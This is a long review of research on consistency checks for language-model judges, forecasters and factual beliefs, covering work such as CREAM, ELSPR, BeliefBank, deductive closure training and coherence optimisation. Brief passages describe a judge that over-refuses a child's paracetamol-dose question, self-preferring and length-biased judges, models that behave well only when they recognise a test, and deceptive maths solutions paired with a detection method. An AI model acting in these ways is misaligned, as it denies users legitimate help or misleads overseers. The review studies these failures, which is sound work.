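The transitivity figures are for sets of four answers, which offer more chances for a violation than triples do. A judge that picked the winner of each pair by coin toss would break transitivity in 62.5% of these sets. The figures also include contradictory ties, such as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

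For the 70-billion-parameter model, violations fell by almost three-quarters while accuracy rose by about one point. Even the larger accuracy gains may partly reflect the scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better, so a method that picks a winner instead of declaring a tie will be right some of the time by chance.

Training a model to reason can make it a less consistent judge. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave scores that contradicted its own choices in 58.8% of cases, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made the model worse at judging.

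An average can also hide a few very inconsistent cases. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Mistral-Small-3.1 produced 17 cycles on its worst document, more than the average of 14 that random choices would produce among the 56 triples.

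### Whether violations predict disagreement with people

Mistral-Small's results also show that a low cycle rate can reveal little about accuracy. Cycles made up only 4.1% of its triples, which would suggest an error rate of about 4% if its errors were independent. But when Gupta and Kumar used its verdicts to rank the eight systems that wrote the summaries, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.071 with the human one. It ordered 15 of the 28 pairs of systems as people did, while guessing would get 14 on average. The other three judges had cycle rates of 0.8–2.2% and matched the human order on 22 to 24 pairs.

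The judge with the most cycles was therefore also the least accurate, but its cycle rate gave no hint of how inaccurate it was.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. After the repair, one judge's ranking agreed with the human ranking on one more pair of systems, and another's agreed on one fewer. Agreement did not change for the other two judges.

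Repair may have so little effect because cycles are most common among answers of similar quality. People may not agree on the order of such answers either, and a wrong label does less harm when the answers are almost equally good. Putting a bad answer far above a good one does more damage, and a judge can do that without creating a cycle.

Violations may be more useful for deciding what to ask a judge. Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around each judge's score had to be to include the human score 90% of the time. The ranges were widest for fluency and factual consistency, which also tended to produce cycles in the most documents. For fluency, one likely reason is that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left the judges little to compare. A developer who saw many cycles on one criterion would have good reason to check that criterion by hand.

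### Training on consistent preferences

Four studies used consistency to improve preference training, each in a different way.

The most direct approach is to remove the labels that cause cycles. In *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Max compared answers written by 14 other models. When cycles connected a group of answers, the method ranked those answers by number of wins and dropped the labels that contradicted the ranking. *ELSPR* then trained a smaller model as a judge on the remaining labels, about 80% of the total.

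When the new judge was trained on all the labels, 64.3% of the answers it compared were part of at least one cycle. Training on the filtered labels reduced this to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth of the labels made little difference, so the improvement came from the choice of labels rather than the smaller dataset. But agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. There may have been little room for improvement, since Yu and colleagues cite a 65.7% rate of agreement between human annotators.

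A filter that ranks answers by wins and drops verdicts that contradict the ranking can strengthen a judge's bias. If the judge usually picks the longer answer, a correct verdict for a short one may create a cycle. The ranking will then favour the long answers, and the filter will drop the correct verdict.

A second approach keeps all the labels but trusts them less when they are unstable. In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), the current model and its previous version both rank five answers to each prompt. Five answers form ten pairs, and if the two versions order eight of them the same way, their consistency C is 0.8. Training then minimises

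C · L(winner over loser) + (1 − C) · L(loser over winner)

where L is the usual training loss for a preference. With C at 0.8, the label counts four times as much as its reverse. The method uses the average of C over all prompts, so it controls how strongly the model learns from its labels in general and does not pick out the wrong ones.

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks after two rounds. All the questions had known answers, so a biased judge could not have inflated the results.

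| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.4% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 40.1% | 80.7% |
| Same method with C set by hand | 50.0% | 81.3% |
| C measured from agreement | 50.5% | 83.4% |
| External reward model, aided by gold labels | 59.4% | 82.1% |

Ordinary self-rewarding seriously damaged Llama-2. Nearly all of the method's benefit on that model came from softening the labels, since a hand-picked value of C did almost as well as a measured one. On Llama-3, most of the gain came from measuring consistency.

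The two versions of Llama-3 eventually ordered 92% of pairs the same way, compared with 46% under ordinary self-rewarding. But the model's rankings were right at most 70% of the time. Because each version learns from the one before, both can easily make the same mistake.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the fourth check in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In ordinary self-rewarding with the small model Mistral-7B, the judge's verdict contradicted the model's implied preference on about half of all pairs, as would be expected by chance. The rate was similar even on pairs the model had just trained on. Training should have made the model's implied preferences on those pairs closely match the old labels, so the new judge's verdicts apparently differed from many of the previous judge's.

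Their method trains the model only on pairs where the two preferences agree, and penalises disagreement. Like Contrast-Consistent Search, it also rewards confidence, to keep the model from assigning a probability of 50% to every pair. To reduce known biases, it averages the judge's verdicts over both orders and two sets of instructions, and in later rounds subtracts points for length.

GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The *length-controlled* win rate estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the model's answer if length had no effect. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after three rounds.

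| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 16.1% → 28.4% | 23.5% → 24.0% | 1,549 → 2,871 |
| Training for agreement | 17.6% → 35.9% | 22.1% → 35.0% | 1,576 → 2,161 |

GPT-4 could still share other preferences with the model, such as for confident answers or bullet points, and controlling for length would not remove their effect. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, provides better evidence. On the pairs where the judge and the implied preference agreed, they were right more often than either was alone. That supports using agreement as a filter, at least when the two sources start out so different.

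No single part of the method explains the result. When the researchers repeated the final round for another version of Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.5% to 24.9% with the full method, to 22.7% without the penalty for disagreement, and to 22.4% without the filter.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge itself. For each pair of answers, the judge writes eight critiques and verdicts. The method averages these verdicts, adds the average of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. If the current verdicts slightly favour the first answer but the earlier labels favour the second more strongly, the new label favours the second. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the others.

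An 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5% after training. It reached 72.5% when trained on human labels instead, and 71.7% when trained on majority votes. The benchmarks have their own labels, many of them from people, so the gain probably doesn't come from an evaluator that shares the model's biases.

Liang and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotation, but they used gold labels to choose the training examples. They left out every pair that the model judged correctly all eight times, and a developer without gold labels couldn't tell those pairs from the ones the model got wrong all eight times.

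The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Retraining without the wrong labels changed the final score only from 73.5% to 73.3%. Errors at this rate seem to do little harm on average, although they could still bias certain kinds of answer.

### Length

With ordinary self-rewarding in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers nearly doubled in length and its win rate rose by 12 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only half a point. Almost all of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a bias toward longer answers.

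Xu and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison between the effects of length bias and cycles. They ranked 20 models by GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and measured how well this ranking matched one based on human votes.

| | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Compare every model with one fixed opponent | 81.4% |
| Compare every model with every other | 85.4% |
| Fixed opponent, corrected for length | 95.0% |
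| Every opponent, corrected for length | 96.4% |

Comparing every model with every other makes cycles matter less, because no model's ranking depends on a single opponent. This raised the correlation with the human ranking by 4 points, while correcting for length raised it by almost 14. The comparison somewhat favours the length correction, because the human ranking had been adjusted for style. Even so, length bias, which order checks don't detect, seems to have done more damage than the inconsistencies they catch.

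Researchers could correct for length bias because they already suspected it and could measure it. A developer who suspects such a bias can test for it directly, for example by adding a redundant paragraph to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

### A preference for the model's own work

Judge models also tend to favour their own output, which Gupta and Kumar list among the models' known biases. A judge with this bias may rank its own work above better work by a person.

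A judge's bias toward its own reports can also pass every order check. Suppose a judge always ranks its own report first, another writer's excellent report second and a poor one third. Swapping the order in which two reports appear doesn't change its verdict, its three pairwise verdicts form no cycle, and its scores can follow the same ranking.

In the self-rewarding loop, the model wrote both answers in every pair, so a general preference for its own work would not favour either one. The model could still favour the answer more typical of its style. The bias is more serious when a developer asks a model to choose between human-written and model-written training examples, because the model would gradually replace better human examples with its own.

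### A misread principle

In constitutional training, a judge can also misapply the principle. Suppose the principle is to choose the less harmful answer, and the judge treats any mention of a drug dose as harmful. A parent asks how much paracetamol is safe for a child. One answer gives the correct dose and a warning, another gives vague advice, and a third is a refusal. The judge ranks the refusal first and the answer with the correct dose last.

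A judge that consistently prefers refusals will rank responses the same way whatever order they are presented in, and its scores will match its choices. Once the model trained on its labels has learned to refuse, that model's implied preferences will match too. Internal Coherence Maximization, which also enforces consistent preferences, could settle on the same ranking if it were predictable to the model.

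The critique stage is unlikely to catch the mistake if the same model writes the critique. The model would flag the dose for the same reason, remove it from the answer and then rate the revised version higher. Using several principles would help only if the model interpreted at least one of them in a way that conflicted with its mistake.

Bai and colleagues saw a related problem in their system. After too much training, their model became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances to most replies. A judge's labels can favor such phrases in every comparison and still be logically consistent. The researchers noticed the problem in the model's answers and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

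## Consistency across different questions

The judge model that treats every mention of a drug dose as harmful passes all the order checks. But if a developer asks the same model whether parents should know the safe dose of paracetamol before giving it to a child, it may well answer yes. That answer conflicts with its ranking, and a check that compares the two could detect this.

These checks also catch errors that majority voting misses. Suppose a model always gives one party a 60% chance of winning an election and always gives the only other party 60% too. Repeating either question would not expose the error, but asking both shows that at least one answer is wrong.

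### Writing the related questions

A developer starts with a question such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" and adds its negation, a paraphrase or a consequence ("Will there be any rain or snow tomorrow?"). The developer can also introduce a second event, such as a football match being cancelled, and ask whether both events will happen, whether at least one will, and how likely one is if the other happens.

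*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules to check such answers. In the table, each expression stands for the probability that a model gives to that event. The last column shows whether a model would pass with the degenerate labelling of 50% for every question.

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | 50% for everything |
|---|---|---|
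| Negation | A + (not A) = 1 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | A = (A in other words) | Passes |
| Consequence | A ≤ B, if A implies B | Passes |
| And | (A and B) is at most the smaller of A and B, and at least A + B − 1 | Passes |
| Or | (A or B) is at least the larger of A and B, and at most A + B | Passes |
| And–or | A + B = (A and B) + (A or B) | Passes |
| But | (A or B) = A + (B but not A) | Fails |
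| Conditional | A × (B given A) = (A and B) | Fails |
| Chained conditional | A × (B given A) × (C given A and B) = (A, B and C) | Fails |
| Expected evidence | A = (A given B) × B + (A given not B) × (1 − B) | Passes |

The researchers took some questions from prediction markets and had models write others from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote questions related to these. For rules that need several events, a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. This filtered out questions that combined unrelated events, such as the value of SpaceX given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka. Another model call rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended relation. The forecasting model answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

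Applying all ten rules to one question takes at least 49 model calls, 21 to make forecasts and 28 to write the related questions. This cost about two cents per question with GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

### Checking models that outperform people

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in models that outperform any available person at a task. Their clearest case was the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. But in 6.1% of 200,000 random positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can tell from such a difference that at least one of the two scores is wrong.

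Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for positions where the engine fails found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low violation rate on random questions may therefore only mean that the search was not thorough enough to find the violations.

Forecasting is another natural test, because nobody knows the answers when the model gives them. The researchers tested two OpenAI models on negations, paraphrases, Bayes' rule, and quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't be lower in 2032 than in 2028. Bayes' rule requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B). The table shows how often the models seriously violated each rule.

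| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because of how the researchers measured it. For negation, the probabilities had to miss their required total by more than 0.2 to count as a bad violation. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap first, so a gap of just over 0.04 was enough.

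Random variation explained little of the inconsistency. Repeating exactly the same question instead of paraphrasing it produced less than a fifth as many bad violations. Most of the paraphrase violations therefore came from the change in wording, and taking more votes on one wording would not have exposed them.

Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. Severe violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrasing and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. The increases may be due to chance, since there were only 104 sets of paraphrases and 51 sets of Bayes questions. Still, there was no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency reduced the others.

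In a third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. The researchers attribute this relatively low rate to the short, simple descriptions of the suspects, which make it easy to apply a simple rule every time, even if the rule is a bad one.

### Contradictions as guaranteed profits

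Forecasts are rarely perfectly consistent, so a developer needs to measure how serious each contradiction is. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices contradict each other, a trader can guarantee a profit whatever happens, and they score the contradiction by the largest such profit.

In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 in one wording and 0.4 in another. The trader does best by moving both prices to 0.555.

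| | Price moved from 0.7 | Price moved from 0.4 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | −0.2321 | +0.3275 | 0.0954 |
| If it doesn't | +0.3943 | −0.2989 | 0.0954 |

For two paraphrases with probabilities a and b, the general formula for the score is

V = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

For a claim and its negation, b is 1 minus the probability of the negation. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the same gap raises the score more near certainty. The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. By this standard, the reasoning model o1-mini violated the negation rule on 58% of the market questions and the conditional rule on 41%.

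### Whether consistent forecasters were more accurate

All the events in this experiment took place after the models' training data ended, but the researchers knew the outcomes when they analysed the results, so they could compare each model's inconsistency with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for some of the rules.

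| | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the two conditional rules was the best predictor of accuracy. A model can't satisfy either rule by answering 50% every time. The negation rule is much easier to satisfy without any relevant knowledge, and on the news questions, models that followed it more closely tended to forecast worse.

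These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. Stronger models also tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten rules combined. The conditional rules seem to add something beyond general ability, but the evidence is weak. It also concerns which models to trust, and doesn't show that a developer could identify a single model's wrong forecasts.

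There is similar evidence from research on people. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked forecasters for extra probabilities about related events. They used the answers to correct each person's forecasts and to give more weight to people whose forecasts were logically consistent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average. Some of that gain may have come from the corrections, so it doesn't directly measure how well inconsistency predicts inaccuracy.

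### Making the forecasts consistent

If consistent models forecast better, making a model more consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program wrote a related question, collected the model's forecasts for both questions, replaced them with the trader's consistent prices and returned the new forecast for the original question. It could repeat the process starting from the repaired forecasts. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

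| Rule used for repair | Violations of that rule | Violations of the conditional rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation worked as intended but made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs helped a little, but the researchers found no reliable improvement overall. The guarantee that repair lowers total squared error doesn't apply here, because the program kept only one of the two forecasts. If a model is worse at questions in negated form, averaging in those answers will make its better ones less accurate.

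Repair can also spread a mistake. Suppose a model gives a team a 40% chance of reaching a final, a 50% chance of winning if it gets there, and a 30% chance of winning the tournament. To be consistent with the first two figures, the last should be their product, 20%. The trader's prices change all three, to 43%, 57% and 25%. If only the 30% was mistaken, the repair has made the other two forecasts worse.

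Each round of repair that used all ten rules would multiply the number of calls by 49, so four rounds would take nearly 6 million calls and cost about $2,500 per question. The researchers therefore tested only a few rules.

### Repairing factual beliefs

Earlier systems applied the same idea to facts. In *BeliefBank* (2021), Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues asked a question-answering model whether 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They also gave a program 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish." The program penalized every broken rule and every answer it changed, then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

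This raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. F1 combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

The gain was large partly because most of the model's errors were false statements that it accepted as true. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The program correctly rejected "vertebrate" because the model had also classified a pine as a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules.

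Sometimes the program changed a right answer to fit other answers. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules treat such features as signs of a cat. If changing the right answer carried a penalty of 0.9 and keeping it broke three weak rules with penalties of 0.4 each, the program would change the answer to say that a rat is a cat, because 0.9 is less than the total penalty of 1.2 for keeping it.

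Kassner and colleagues also tried including the model's earlier answers when asking it a new question. This usually helped, but including its mistaken answer that a poodle is not a mammal changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog, so the two answers were consistent but both wrong.

Writing rules by hand limits such a system to a few subjects. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which uses a second model to predict whether one statement implies or contradicts another. On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised one model's F1 from 83.1% to 91.4%, while using the hand-made rules instead raised it to 86.2%. The second model may have found useful relations that the hand-made list lacked. ConCoRD also ignored relations that the second model predicted with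 confidence below a threshold, which the researchers had tuned on labelled questions.

### Training on the consequences of a claim

BeliefBank and ConCoRD change a model's answers but leave the model as it was. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, turn the repaired answers into training labels. In the version without outside data, the method works like this:

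1. The model writes a set of factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes some statements that follow from it and some that contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A program finds the most probable set of true/false labels that respects these relations.
5. The model trains on the labels.

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to "country music originated in the UK." It gives 20% to a consequence, "the UK is famous for country music," and 90% to a contradicting claim, "country music originated in the US." If the first claim is labeled true, the second must be true and the third false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first claim is labeled false, the second can be false and the third true, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The first claim is therefore labeled false, even though the model gave it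 a 60% probability of being true.

The same calculation can change a right answer to a wrong one. If the model gives 60% to a true claim and 90% to a false one that contradicts it, the calculation accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

On average, the corrections helped. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on claims about well-known people, places and things.

| | Accuracy |
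|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7% |
| Training on the original claims only | 80.0% |
| Adding consequences and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

The extra statements were useful only with the consistency step, and even then the 3.5-point lead over training on the original claims alone is within the variation between runs. In a separate test with pairs of contradictory claims, the model marked both claims true in 34.4% of pairs initially and in 19.2% after training with the full method.

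The method can also start from facts that a developer trusts, keep them labeled as true, and train the model on what follows from them. After ordinary training on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence," the model could answer only 2.2% of questions that named the parent and asked for the child. Training on the consequences as well raised this to 48.3%. The trusted facts determine which statement gets corrected when two conflict, but the model still writes the consequences.

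### Answers and judgments about them

Another related question is whether the model's own answer is true. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used this question to detect false answers. If the model judges its answer true, the answer and the judgment are either both right or both wrong. If it judges the answer false, exactly one of them is right.

The researchers trained two small classifiers on numbers from inside the model. One estimates the chance that the model's answer is false, and the other estimates the chance that the model's own judgment of that answer is mistaken. Suppose the first classifier gives an answer a 30% chance of being false. The model then judges the answer to be false, and the second classifier gives that judgment a 20% chance of being mistaken, which implies an 80% chance that the answer is false. Training penalises the gap between 30%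 and 80%.

Both classifiers also train on answers and judgments that the researchers had checked, and these gold labels determine which classifier has to change when the two conflict. The logical rule alone would be satisfied if the classifiers labeled both a false answer and the model's mistaken approval of it as correct. Mi and colleagues found that linking the classifiers improved detection across four datasets and four models. After training, a developer needs only the first classifier, so the method adds little computation.

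### When the relation itself is wrong

The rule connecting an answer to a judgment about it is true by definition. Most relations between questions are less certain, especially when a model supplies them. In one of the examples Paleka and colleagues used to teach their checking model, the question is whether half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the stated consequence is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. That follows only if the world's population doesn't fall below 6 billion.

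Even deliberately written consistency rules can be too strict. Pres and colleagues illustrate factual consistency with the claims that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Their formula requires contradictory claims to get opposite labels. Taken literally, it would penalise a model for correctly marking both claims false.

Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 consequences and contradictions that Llama 2 had written, and found 74 valid. When the model checked these relations itself, it kept only 33, of which 27 were valid. The check raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but also discarded 47 valid relations. In the experiments that started from labelled claims, accuracy after training rose only slightly with the check, from 80.6% to 81.7%.

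The error rate was higher when the researchers used made-up facts to test whether a model could absorb new information. Only 30–36% of the model's conclusions strictly followed from those facts, though the researchers judged 69–78% plausible. For example, after learning the made-up fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport, the model concluded that he was born in Finland.

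At these rates, many contradictions would be false alarms. Suppose 74 of 100 relations are valid, and a model's answers break 10% of the valid relations and half of the invalid ones. That produces about 7 real contradictions and 13 false alarms. As with the judge of Lean translations, the share of false alarms would grow as the model improved.

A false relation can do more damage when a program uses it for repair. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to "a penguin is a bird" and 5% to "a penguin can fly," but wrongly lists the second as a consequence of the first. Deductive closure training would assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to both being true and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to both being false, so it would train the model to deny that a penguin is a bird. ConCoRD favours combinations in which a claim and its consequence are both true, which makes a few doubtful consequences less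 likely to overturn a well-supported claim.

Bad relations can also hide errors. A model that labels "whales are fish" as true may generate "whales have gills" as a consequence and label that true as well. The two labels are consistent, so the check doesn't flag them and the model trains on both errors.

People can help here even when they can't judge the answers. Fluri and colleagues filtered their generated paraphrases by hand, which required no knowledge of the future. Similarly, a reviewer can reject the claim about Asia's population without knowing how many people will live there in 2050.

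## Whether more consistent models make fewer errors

Making answers more consistent improved Llama 2's factual claims but made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts worse. Whether developers should make consistency a general aim of training depends on which result is more common and what causes each.

### The case for optimising consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that more consistent models should make fewer errors. They want to reduce sycophancy and to stop models from learning "A is B" without learning "B is A." They doubt that more data will solve these problems, because developers have already used most of the easily obtained text and the problems remain.

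The general objective uses a relation R between questions and a relation S between answers. Whenever a set of questions satisfies R, the answers must satisfy S. For paraphrases, R holds when the questions have the same meaning, and S holds when the answers agree. A developer can define a new check by changing R and S without changing the training method.

The objective also covers a model's statements about itself. A developer can test a statement that the model would refuse a certain request by making the request, but needs gold labels to check a statement that it gets 70% of maths questions right.

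Pres and colleagues suggest either adding consistency to a second objective that rules out trivial solutions, or considering only models that satisfy every constraint and choosing the one that does best on that objective. Another option is to train the model towards the consistent answers closest to its current ones, as deductive closure training does. The second objective can be accuracy on known data or closeness to an earlier version of the model. Closeness would stop a model from marking everything false, but it would also preserve the earlier version's mistakes.

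One objection is that this only moves the difficulty into writing the rules. Pres and colleagues reply that models can judge whether two answers fit together, because this is much easier than writing consistent answers. That is probably true of paraphrases, but Llama 2 was wrong about roughly a quarter of the consequences and contradictions it generated.

Another objection is that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers. To prevent this, they propose also rewarding helpful and specific answers. They don't settle how much accuracy a model might lose on tasks where its answer should depend on context, but they would accept some loss for a model that could reliably explain its own behaviour.

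A third concern is that strong pressure for consistency could make a model form a stable picture of itself. Such a model might recognise tests and behave well only during them. Pres and colleagues think that models able to describe their own behaviour would be easier to oversee, but they still want developers to test for deception.

### A theory of why coherence can help

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain how methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization can improve accuracy without gold labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

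χ = Σ<sub>n</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p(a<sub>n</sub> | question n and all the earlier questions and answers)

This resembles mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each answer from only the earlier ones rather than all the others. The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set of answers.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by choosing the most probable answer to each question. In an example from the paper, a model gives a 30% probability that someone puts mayonnaise on burgers and 35% that they use mustard. For fries, it gives 30% for mayonnaise and 35% for ketchup. But anyone who uses mayonnaise on one uses it on both, so the probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

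Coherence also measures how short a program describing the answers could be. A set of answers with a coherence of −100 needs a program of about 100 bits, and a less predictable set needs a longer one. Maximising coherence therefore favours answers that follow a pattern the model already knows over answers with many exceptions.

Qiu and colleagues prove that short descriptions make accuracy on a sample more informative. Suppose a developer has gold labels for N randomly chosen questions, and the model's answers to all the questions take D bits to describe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between accuracy on the sample and accuracy on all the questions is at most

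√((2D + log<sub>2</sub> e + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 gold labels and δ at 5%, the limit is 32 percentage points for a 100-bit description and 15 points for a 20-bit description. With no gold labels, there is no limit, however coherent the answers are.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about which model should measure coherence in a method that maximises accuracy on the gold labels minus a penalty for long descriptions. The method's guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process.

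The proof assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the probability a model assigns to the whole set, which is only roughly true of language models. It also concerns very unlucky samples. The researchers point out that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than others in typical cases, and they haven't compared the method directly with others.

The theorem also doesn't cover training on coherence alone. For that case, the paper offers a conjecture, supported by an informal argument that a pretrained model already reflects the data it learned from, so coherence under that model indirectly rewards agreement with the data.

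They give a similar reply to the worry that the method could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretraining text contains so much contrary evidence that the model should assign the theory a low probability. But they don't settle whether this is enough to identify the right answers. It seems least likely to work for common misconceptions, which appear often in the training text.

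In one experiment, a small Llama model answered 100 school maths problems and then repeatedly replaced its answers with new ones, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But the runs' best rounds averaged 45.9%, so most runs had passed their peak by the end, and finding the peak would have required gold labels. Some runs collapsed in early trials, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original prompt.

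A second experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each one alone. When it read about five solutions to related problems together, the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did.

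This suggests that even a weak model can use consistency to find errors in work it can't judge directly. But GPT-5 produced these errors on request, so they may not have followed a common rule. Wrong solutions based on the same false belief might predict one another just as well as correct ones do.

### Consistent models that repeat medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether more consistent models are more reliable. They used ten models from five companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

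Each model had to write something with a particular property, then judge whether what it wrote had that property. In one kind of test, the model had to give a correct answer with a flawed explanation and later judge whether the explanation was flawed. In another, it had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question. The 3,951 tests were of 12 kinds and covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. None required a gold label for what the model wrote.

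The researchers corrected the scores for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, a model that agrees with itself 75% of the time scores 0.5. Models averaged 0.89 when recognising their own examples of a concept, but about zero when recognising explanations they had deliberately left incomplete. When the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, about 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test, so most of the inconsistency was stable rather than random.

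They then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that language models had made and physicians had confirmed. For each model and each medical concept, such as triage, they calculated the share of the mistakes that the model repeated. They related this share, m, to the model's accuracy on medical exam questions, A, and its consistency, C:

log(m / (1 − m)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>A + β<sub>2</sub>C

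Exam accuracy averaged 90%, and more accurate models repeated fewer mistakes. Among models with the same exam accuracy, the more consistent ones repeated more mistakes (β<sub>2</sub> = 1.116). A model that scores 0.2 higher on consistency has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. If the less consistent model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the more consistent one would repeat about 35%.

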